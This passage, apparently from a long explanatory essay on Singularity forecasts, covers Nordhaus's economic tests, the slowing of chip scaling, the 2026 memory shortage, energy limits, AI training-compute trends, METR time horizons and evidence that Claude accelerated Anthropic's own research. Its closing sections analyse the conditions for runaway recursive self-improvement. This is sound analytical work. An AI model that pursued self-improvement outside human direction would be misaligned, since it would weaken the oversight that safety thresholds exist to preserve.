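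The same test applies to Bloom's results. If machines do the research and each doubling of chip density makes them twice as fast, research effort doubles each time, while the effort needed to keep up the pace rises by only 14 percent. If the first doubling takes two years, all the doublings together take less than five. So the most famous evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not by itself rule out a runaway in chip design. The calculation leaves out factories, experiments and anything else that faster thinking cannot speed up, which account for part of the spending behind the 18-fold figure.

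The outlook for the whole economy is quite different. If US productivity doubles every 40 years, roughly its twentieth-century pace, and research productivity halves every 13 years, each doubling takes about eight times as much research as the last. Even if researchers became twice as fast, maintaining that pace would take several times as many of them.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who had measured two centuries of progress in computing, asked how an approaching Singularity would show up in economic statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) defined the Singularity as the point after which rapid improvement in computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply. An economics journal published the final version (Nordhaus 2021).

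His analysis depends on how easily information can replace other things. It cannot replace food, and most production still needs labor, energy and materials. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly buyers switch to something when its relative price falls. Buyers spend a larger share of their money on the cheaper good if the elasticity is above 1, and a smaller share if it is below 1, even though they buy more of the good in both cases.

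Suppose people spend 10 percent of their money on information, and its price falls a thousandfold compared with everything else. With an elasticity of 1.25, information's share of spending rises to 38 percent, and overall growth speeds up as the fastest-improving part of the economy comes to dominate it. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share falls to about a third of 1 percent. The slow-improving parts then dominate, and further progress in computing eventually makes almost no difference to growth.

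The same logic applies to whether computers and other information capital can replace workers in production. According to Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant, because capital earns a growing share of income. This route to a Singularity therefore requires neither a shrinking doubling time nor machines that design their successors.

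Nordhaus compared the model's predictions with data, mainly from the United States. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarizes six tests.

| What the model predicts | What the data showed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Failed |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Failed |
| Capital becomes much cheaper | Outside computers, prices fell slowly | Failed |
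| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises toward 100% | It was rising by about 0.5% a year | Passed, but about a century away |
| Information's share of the capital stock rises | It was rising | Passed, but more than a century away |

The slowdown in productivity also counts against Smart's claim that rapid progress was hidden from view. If computers were improving cars, factories and offices at an accelerating rate, some of the gain should have appeared in output per worker, although statisticians may miss improvements in quality.

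Some of the tests depend heavily on the model. Nordhaus expected wages to rise faster because each worker would have more and better capital. Many people who expect advanced AI instead predict that machines will compete with workers and push wages down, so slow wage growth does not count against their view.

The model's acceleration is also gradual, so it would show up in the statistics over decades. The tests are much less informative about a sudden change. If machines reached the human level and then took over research, as Solomonoff imagined, most of the acceleration would come in the last few years before the Singularity, and earlier economic data could look ordinary. Nordhaus published his results in January 2021, before AI systems that write text and computer code came into wide use.

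## The slowing of chip improvement, 2004 to 2026

In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Moore's law was dead, meaning that he no longer expected the price of chips to fall. Within a week Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said that it was alive and well, meaning that he expected the number of transistors in a package to grow from 100 billion to a trillion by 2030. Until about 2004 they would have had little to disagree about, because transistors were becoming smaller, cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient all at once. Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates depend on computing speed per dollar, so it matters which of these improvements continued.

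### Dennard scaling

A transistor on a chip is a switch. A voltage on its gate lets current flow through a channel underneath. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens if engineers divide every dimension of the transistor, and every voltage, by the same factor k:

- Each transistor takes up 1/k² of the area, so k² times as many fit on a chip.
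- Each one switches k times as fast.
- Each switch uses 1/k³ of the energy, because the energy depends on the capacitance (which falls by k) times the square of the voltage (which falls by k²).

The power that a given area of chip uses is the number of transistors times the energy per switch times the switching rate:

k² × 1/k³ × k = 1

So the power per unit area does not change. In a typical generation k was about 1.4, so a chip held twice as many transistors, ran them 40 percent faster, and got no hotter. The team tested the idea with k = 5 by shrinking the channel from 5 micrometers to 1. Once they rescaled the currents and voltages, the small transistor behaved almost exactly like the large one.

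### Leakage and the end of rising clock speeds

The 1974 paper also described the exception that later ended this kind of scaling. A transistor never switches off completely. As the gate voltage drops below a threshold, the current falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. At room temperature, the current falls at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts. If the threshold is 300 millivolts, shrinking the transistor by a factor of 1.4 lowers it to about 214, and the switched-off transistor leaks about 27 times as much. This hardly mattered when thresholds were around 2 volts and chips had a few thousand transistors. By the early 2000s, thresholds were a few tenths of a volt and chips had tens of millions of transistors.

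The layer that insulates the gate leaked too. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), significant current gets through once the layer is less than seven atoms thick. Chip makers switched in 2007 to a hafnium-based insulator, which can do the same job in a thicker layer, but the change did not solve the threshold problem. A presentation by the National Research Council (2011) puts the lowest workable threshold voltage at 200 to 300 millivolts and the supply voltage at least three times higher, so the supply has stayed close to 1 volt.

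If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of k, and the power per unit area rises by a factor of k² × 1/k × k = k², which means it doubles with every generation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that designers had already used up their safety margin by splitting each instruction into shorter steps, which raised clock speeds faster than the transistors improved. Processors were approaching 130 watts, about the most that air can cool.

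Intel's 386 ran at 16 megahertz in 1985 and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, so clock speed doubled every 2.4 years. In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. It would have reached about 1,000 gigahertz if clock speed had kept doubling at the earlier rate.

Manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. With the same power, two slower cores at a lower voltage can do more work than one fast core, but only if a program can divide its work between them. If a tenth of the program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. The Council expected multicore chips to reach their own power limit within a few years, and it saw more promise in circuits designed for one kind of task.

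Extra cores help Solomonoff's speed explosion less than a faster clock would, because they mainly provide more designers rather than faster ones. Relying on extra cores is less of a problem for reaching the brain threshold, since the brain itself runs billions of slow neurons in parallel.

### Five trends that separated

The table compares the old rates of improvement with recent ones. The density, price and speed figures come mostly from the Taiwanese company TSMC, the largest maker of chips that other companies design. Its manufacturing processes include, from oldest to newest, N5 (5-nanometer), N3, N2 and the planned A14.

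| Quantity | Earlier rate | Recent rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density of logic transistors | Doubled about every 2 years | Doubled in about 6 years, 2020–2025 |
| Price per transistor | Halved every 17 months | Up 25–30% from N3 to N2 |
| Speed | One processor gained over 50% a year for 16 years | New processes add 5–6% a year at the same power |
| Operations per joule | Doubled every 1.6 years until 2000 | Doubled every 2 years on AI chips |
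| Bits per DRAM chip | Doubled every 1.7 years, 1970–2004 | Doubled about every 4 years, 2004–2023 |

Growth in the number of transistors per processor, which is what most people now mean by Moore's law, has slowed the least. According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, the number rose from 2,300 in 1971 to 8 billion in 2015. That is 41 percent a year, or a doubling every two years. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, a doubling every 1.9 years since 2015. But Blackwell consists of two chips in one package, each about as large as printing equipment can make it. Each chip has 104 billion transistors, a doubling every 2.4 years. Much of the recent growth therefore comes from using more silicon, which the buyer has to pay for.

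The transistors themselves are shrinking much more slowly. TSMC reports a 1.6-fold increase in logic density from N5 to its improved 3-nanometer process, N3E. *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips* (Tom's Hardware) reports a further gain of up to 20 percent for N2, or 15 percent on a chip that mixes logic with memory and analog circuits. For A14, TSMC promises a little over 20 percent more logic density than N2. At that pace, density would take roughly ten years to double. These figures are TSMC's own, so they are unlikely to understate the gains.

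New processes also arrive less often. N3 went into volume production in 2022, N2 in the last quarter of 2025, and A14 should follow in 2028, so the old two-year interval has become nearly three years. Moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front, has also been slow. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that Samsung plans it for 2027 and that Intel planned it for a process called 20A, which it then canceled. Intel introduced it in its next process, 18A. TSMC's version, A16, was due to be ready for production in the second half of 2026. TSMC will not adopt the newest and most precise printing machines, known as High-NA EUV, until 2030, when its chief executive expects them to be mature and cheap enough, according to *台积电法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%* (张, 2026).

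Price is the best evidence for Huang's side. Chip makers print chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. onvista's *TSMC* (2026) puts a 3-nanometer wafer at about $20,000 and a 2-nanometer wafer at about $30,000. If a wafer costs 50 percent more and holds 15 to 20 percent more transistors, each transistor costs 25 to 30 percent more, assuming the same share of chips works. The newer wafer could cost at most $24,000 without raising the price per transistor.

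Those are prices, and TSMC's production costs are far lower. TSMC kept 66.4 percent of its revenue after production costs in the third quarter of 2026, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports, although the start of 2-nanometer production had reduced that share slightly. Wafers usually get cheaper as a process matures, but prices may rise in the short term. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes possible 2027 increases of 5 to 10 percent for advanced wafers and up to 20 percent for the packaging that joins processors to memory. TSMC had not confirmed these increases.

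If transistors cost more on the newest process than on the one before, the chips with the cheapest transistors are made on an older process. In that case, Moore's original law has stopped for now, even though the largest chips keep growing. Customers buy 2-nanometer chips anyway because these chips use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed.

Energy efficiency has improved faster than density or price. Electronic Design's *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (2016) reports that the number of calculations per unit of energy rose more than ten-billionfold from the mid-1940s to 2000 and that growth then slowed. The efficiency of leading AI chips has grown by 40 percent a year, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, which uses data from before Blackwell. Better transistors explain only part of this growth. By TSMC's figures, the move from N5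 to N2 roughly halved the energy needed for the same work, but it took more than five years. The rest has to come from chip design, for example circuits that only multiply large tables of numbers.

Memory is hard to shrink for a different reason. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, and a capacitor that is too small doesn't hold enough charge to read reliably. Intel's first successful DRAM chip held about 1,000 bits in 1970, and chips with a billion bits were on sale by about 2004. Samsung announced a chip with 32 billion bits in 2023.

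### The memory shortage of 2026

The price of DRAM fell by about 36 percent a year on the long-run trend that Farmer and Lafond measured, but in 2026 it rose steeply. Contract prices went up by about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third, and the market research firm TrendForce cited reports of another 20 percent in the fourth, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Together, these increases would triple the price in nine months. TrendForce itself forecast a rise of 10 to 15 percent for the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), which would make the total increase a little under threefold.

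A threefold rise in price undoes about two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Farmer and Lafond's model predicted that the logarithm of the price would fall by about 0.34 in nine months, but it rose by about 1.1. The difference is nearly four times the size of a typical yearly shock, so a forecaster using the model would not have expected it, even with the model's wide error ranges.

The main cause was demand from AI data centers. Manufacturers gave priority to high-bandwidth memory (stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside an AI processor), which left less capacity for ordinary memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory takes 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will take 68 percent in 2027, while their total capital spending rises by half. If these estimates are right, their capital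 spending on everything else will fall by about 9 percent in 2027.

The shortage may even affect processor design. Nvidia was reportedly considering stacks of 8 memory chips instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra processor. Each processor would have a third less memory, but the same amount of DRAM would supply 50 percent more processors.

Reports disagree about the supply of memory chips. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. In December TrendForce said the number of bits shipped was still growing (聯合新聞網, *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, 2026). Both could be true if the cuts fall mainly on buyers without long-term contracts. Neither suggests that prices will soon start falling again. *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing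 After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives quarterly forecasts for 2027 that add up to a further price rise of 8 to 31 percent.

Kurzweil's chart shows what $1,000 buys, and for memory that amount fell by about two-thirds. The drop doesn't mean that memory technology got worse. DRAM prices also rose sharply from 2016 to 2018 and then fell, and under Wright's law the extra production should eventually make memory cheaper. In Kurzweil's equations, more spending on computing speeds up progress, but in 2026 it first made the hardware more expensive because a new memory factory takes years to build.

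### Physical limits

The name "2-nanometer" identifies a generation of chips and does not measure anything on them. In 2021, IBM demonstrated a type of transistor with the same basic structure as those in N2. Its current flows through silicon sheets 5 nanometers thick, or about 20 atoms, since silicon atoms are about a quarter of a nanometer apart. Halving that thickness four times would leave little more than one atom. Long before that, electrons would leak through barriers that should stop them, and one missing atom would change how a transistor behaves. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*, Moore expected in 2005 that the industry would reach fundamental limits in 10 to 20 years.

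The physicist Rolf Landauer found a limit on energy in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (not the shrinking factor above) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A forum post, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, calculates that a transistor in TSMC's 5-nanometer chips of 2020 used 1,175 times Landauer's minimum energy each time it switched. Chips can't close all of that gap, because heat can flip a bit by accident. In a simple model, this happens with probability e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At Landauer's minimum, kT ln 2, the bit flips half the time. A chip with 100 billion transistors running at one gigahertz has 10²⁰ chances of an error every second, so keeping errors to about one a second requires E to be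 about 66 times Landauer's minimum. That leaves room to reduce the 2020 switching energy by a factor of roughly 18.

Transistors account for only part of a chip's energy use, however, because chips also use energy to charge wires and lose some through leakage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated the minimum for each of the three. (CMOS is the standard type of circuit in today's chips.) Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times that of 2023 chips, with a range from 50 to 1,000 times. If efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, chips will reach the central estimate around 2039, and the ends of the range around 2035 and 2044.

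Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) sounds more pessimistic, and describes conventional chips as "fast approaching practical limits". The two views are compatible, because a 200-fold improvement is less than eight doublings, and efficiency had already doubled about 33 times by 2000.

These limits leave plenty of room for a machine that matches the brain. At the central estimate, a conventional chip using 20 watts, about as much as a brain, could do nearly 10¹⁷ four-bit operations per second. That is about 90 times the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough, though the operations he counted are more precise.

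Kurzweil's curve has much less room before it reaches the estimated efficiency limit for conventional chips. By his formula, $1,000 will buy 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations per second in 2045. A conventional chip at the limit would need about 500 megawatts for that, the output of a fair-sized power station. If a $1,000 machine can use at most one kilowatt, the formula passes the limit in about 2030. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips close to Landauer's limit could be about a million times more efficient than today's. Even with those chips, Kurzweil's 2045 machine would need about 50 kilowatts.

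### Successors to the silicon chip

Broderick and Kurzweil expected such saturation and argued that a new kind of hardware would take over. The National Research Council notes that each earlier change of hardware made computing cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient. A successor doesn't have to be better at everything. The CMOS circuits that chip makers adopted in the 1980s were slower than the ones they replaced, but used less than a tenth of the energy per operation.

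| Candidate | Possible advantage | Notable achievement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stacked silicon | More components on the same area | Flash memory with more than 300 layers, on sale |
| Carbon nanotubes | Faster switching for less energy | A processor with about 14,000 transistors (MIT, 2019) |
| Reversible circuits | Energy use below Landauer's minimum | Small test circuits |
| Light instead of electric current | Moving data with less energy | Links between computers in data centers |
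| Quantum computers | Enormous speedups on certain problems | A 105-qubit Google chip whose error correction improved with size (2024) |
| Brain-like chips | No energy spent on idle neurons | An Intel research system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons (2024) |

Stacking is the only candidate now used on a large industrial scale to store or process data, and Kurzweil correctly predicted in 2001 that circuits would become three-dimensional. It works best for memory. Stacked processors are hard to cool because heat from the inner layers must pass through the outer ones. Stacking also saves less money than shrinking did, since manufacturers have to make every layer.

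Nanotubes, Kurzweil's other suggestion, are much further behind, with a processor about as complex as those of the late 1970s. They also control electrons with an energy barrier, as silicon transistors do, and the Council warned that the many proposed replacements that work this way face power limits of their own. Reversible circuits avoid Landauer's minimum, which applies only to erasing bits, because they keep the information. They can also recover most of the energy, but they do this well only when they run slowly, so a fast machine would need many more of them. Quantum computers are no faster than ordinary ones at most tasks.

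The timing is also a problem for Broderick's Spike, which requires ever shorter intervals between new technologies. Computers went from relays to integrated circuits in about 25 years, ending in the 1960s. They have used integrated circuits for the 60 years since, including the more than 20 years since clock speeds stalled.

Kurzweil's defenders could answer that the change has already happened, with graphics processors (GPUs), which have thousands of simple arithmetic units working at the same time. GPUs took over much of the heaviest computing after single processors stopped getting faster, and nearly all large AI models now run on them or similar chips. On a graph of calculations per dollar, GPUs look like the next curve in the series.

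GPUs use the same transistors as other processors, often from the same TSMC factories, so they are not a new kind of hardware in Kurzweil's sense. His five kinds differ in the physical device that does the switching. GPUs therefore have the same leakage, wafer prices and energy limits as other processors. Their advantage comes from giving more of the chip to arithmetic and from using shorter numbers, and designers can't repeat either step indefinitely. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers takes three halvings, which leaves only two more before a number is a single bit. GPUs kept computing power growing for work that can run in parallel, but they have not raised the limit on how far it can grow.

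## Computing for AI and the return of the acceleration argument, 2012 to 2026

Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on how much computing $1,000 would buy, but AI companies now spend far more than that to train a single model. People who argue that a Singularity is approaching therefore now cite curves of how much computing goes into training AI models and what the models can do. These curves rise much faster than Moore's law, though most of the growth in computing comes from higher spending. In late 2026 an outside review also found signs at one company that AI was speeding up its own development.

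### Training compute since 2012

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated that the number of operations used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

A 3.4-month doubling time means growth of about 11.5-fold a year. Chips were not improving nearly that fast, so most of the growth had to come from using more of them for longer. Two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such experiments would soon become unaffordable. At constant prices, the cost of a $10 million experiment would have risen to $15 billion within three years.

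Growth did slow down. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organization Epoch AI, updated on 5 November 2026, shows training compute for the leading language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of fourfold to sixfold. Over eight years, training compute would multiply by about 300 million at OpenAI's rate and by about 400,000 at the fivefold rate. The two series cover different kinds of models, which may explain part of the gap.

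The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to match the brain. At that speed, the same computation would take about 16,000 years. If the run lasted 100 days, the machines averaged nearly 60,000 times that speed. The largest computers are therefore far past the brain threshold, so forecasters can no longer use it to estimate how long to wait.

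### Where fivefold growth comes from

Training compute grows when chips deliver more performance per dollar, when runs last longer, and when developers use more dollars' worth of chips at once. These factors multiply, so a factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation. Its share is:

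ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.25

At 1.4-fold growth a year, the share would be about a fifth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* adds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. The last row of the table is the remainder.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More performance per dollar | 1.49 | 25% |
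| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More dollars' worth of chips at once | 2.4 | 54% |
| All three multiplied | 5 | 100% |

Longer runs and larger clusters both raise training costs, and together they imply an increase of 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's separate estimate for costs is 3.5-fold, though the estimates cover different periods. The quarter that comes from better chips hasn't been smooth either. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

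Each source of growth in training compute has a limit, including longer training runs. On the current trend, runs will last a year by about 2029, with a range from 2026 to 2036, and Epoch AI thinks runs longer than that are unlikely. A very long run may be out of date before it ends, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

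How large clusters can grow depends on how much money and electricity people are willing to commit. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI computing, which was possible because other companies and users had most of it. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so a training run that grows fivefold a year doubles its share of the supply each year. If it started with 1 percent, it would need the whole supply within seven years. The prime-number search that impressed Broderick sped up in much the same way.

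Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1 percent of world economic output. The total computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so spending on chips grows about 1.7-fold a year. If all AI investment grew at that rate, it would reach a tenth of world output in about five years. Investors can also decide to spend less, but the knowledge of how to make better chips would remain.

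The largest AI data centers are approaching a gigawatt, enough power for about a million American homes, and each takes about two years to build. If a one-gigawatt cluster's computing power grew 3.6-fold a year while its chips became 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, within seven years it would need as much electricity as the whole United States now uses. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, and they might last longer if AI greatly enlarged the economy that pays for it. But electricity supply and construction time could limit growth long before chips reach the physical limits of efficiency.

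### The uncertain contribution of better algorithms

Developers also find ways to get the same result from less computing. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* gives some early examples. The training compute needed to match a well-known image-recognition network halved every 17 months. In translation, a new design called the Transformer beat a system from three years earlier with 61 times less computing.

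*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects later estimates of this "algorithmic efficiency" for language models. The lowest estimate is that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Another is threefold a year for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the highest is tenfold a year for all stages together. Over five years, 1.5-fold annual growth makes training about 8 times as efficient, and tenfold growth makes it 100,000 times as efficient.

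The range is so wide partly because researchers usually estimate how much a model should have improved from extra computing alone, then credit the rest to algorithms. Any error in the computing estimate therefore carries over into the estimate of algorithmic efficiency, and companies have released little information about training compute since 2024.

If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows fivefold, the combined effect is like a 15-fold annual increase in computing. The falling price of chip performance then accounts for only about 15 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast based only on Moore's law would miss most of what has been driving AI.

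Better algorithms may still depend on more hardware. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so progress in software could stall if computing stopped growing. Another possible explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have larger computers. Whether software progress depends on hardware matters for the runaway step. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI improves only software. If the loop is strong enough, limits on hardware would not prevent very rapid progress.

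### Time horizons

The measure that people now extrapolate most like Moore's law is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of succeeding at a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of three-hour tasks. The hours are human working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

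*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that horizons had been doubling every seven months and now double about every four. A 12-hour horizon would grow to 2,000 hours, a working year, in two and a half years at the faster rate and in a little over four at the slower one.

Anthropic's own examples don't show a steady acceleration. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do 90-minute tasks, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. Task length therefore doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Three models from one company are too few to establish a slowdown, but they show how much the rate depends on the starting point.

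METR put the horizon of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least" 16 hours, about the longest it could measure without new tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If a test has only five tasks longer than 16 hours, succeeding on three of them instead of two moves the model from below 50 percent to above it. Beyond 16 hours, the estimate therefore depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve, which made the test unreliable for judging whether the trend was speeding up.

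The time horizon could also falsely suggest a Singularity. A model that succeeded half the time on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve would become vertical even if the model had improved steadily. Reaching that point would be important, but it would not show that intelligence was exploding.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A test becomes useless for comparing models once they get nearly everything right. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining 37 tests. It estimates each test's difficulty along with each model's ability, so it can compare models that are too far apart to take the same tests.

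The best score has risen at a steady rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. In older technologies, Nagy and colleagues could not distinguish this kind of two-piece curve, with one jump in the growth rate followed by steady progress, from continuous acceleration.

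A straight line on this index is hard to interpret because the points have no natural size. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, which makes 14 points a 1.2-million-fold improvement. They also estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, which gives a more useful conversion, with 14 points a year equal to about 8.6-fold growth in computing. Actual computing grew fivefold a year, which leaves a factor of 1.7 for better algorithms, near the bottom of the estimated range. The conversion is rough, though. It makes 6 points a year equal to only 2.5-fold growth, less than developers were getting from extra computing alone.

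On these figures, steady growth in spending and ordinary research could explain the recent trend. Runaway progress also requires AI systems that make the next improvement come sooner.

### Claude's work on Claude

*When AI builds itself* looks for that effect inside Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude quadrupled their output, but the company thinks the true figure was lower.

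Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. In one test, it tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Its average speedup rose from 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In another project, a team of Claude agents studied how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

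Anthropic's evidence on research judgment is weaker. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and it asked Claude what to do next in each case. A second copy of Claude, which had access to the session's outcome, rated the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated Claude's suggestion better only about 20 percent of the time.

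Faster coding doesn't speed up an AI company's overall work by the same amount, and Anthropic had already found that human code review was becoming a bottleneck. Researchers who want to know how much AI speeds up AI progress therefore have to measure the progress itself.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this point (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The essay shows that he took the prospect of rapid progress seriously, but it does not measure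 how fast AI was improving.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

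METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. This is the most direct evidence so far for the feedback that Good and Solomonoff described, although people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors go faster, so outsiders can't check the figure of 80 percent.

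The result also depends on three models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi acknowledges that public models alone could look like a steady trend with one jump, but he argues that the internal models rule this out. The comparison is fair only if it also dates older models by when they finished training, since public release can come months later.

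Five days after METR's report, Anthropic changed its position and said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from July had already crossed it.

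### How strong the loop has to be

A doubled pace is not yet a runaway. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. In their model, that happens if:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The first factor is how much algorithms improve when research effort increases. The paper sets it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. The last factor is 6.5, from the relationship between computing and the Epoch index. The middle factor must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15 percent more productive.

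To estimate the actual gain, the paper uses Anthropic staff's claim that Claude quadrupled their output. Claude had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. That is already too little, and the true figure is probably lower because the staff probably overestimated their gain.

This conclusion depends heavily on the uncertain figure for algorithmic efficiency. If the same research effort improves algorithms faster, each increase in effort achieves more, and the loop requires less help from AI.

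| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain per point needed for the loop to sustain itself |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | Over 40% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7–8% |

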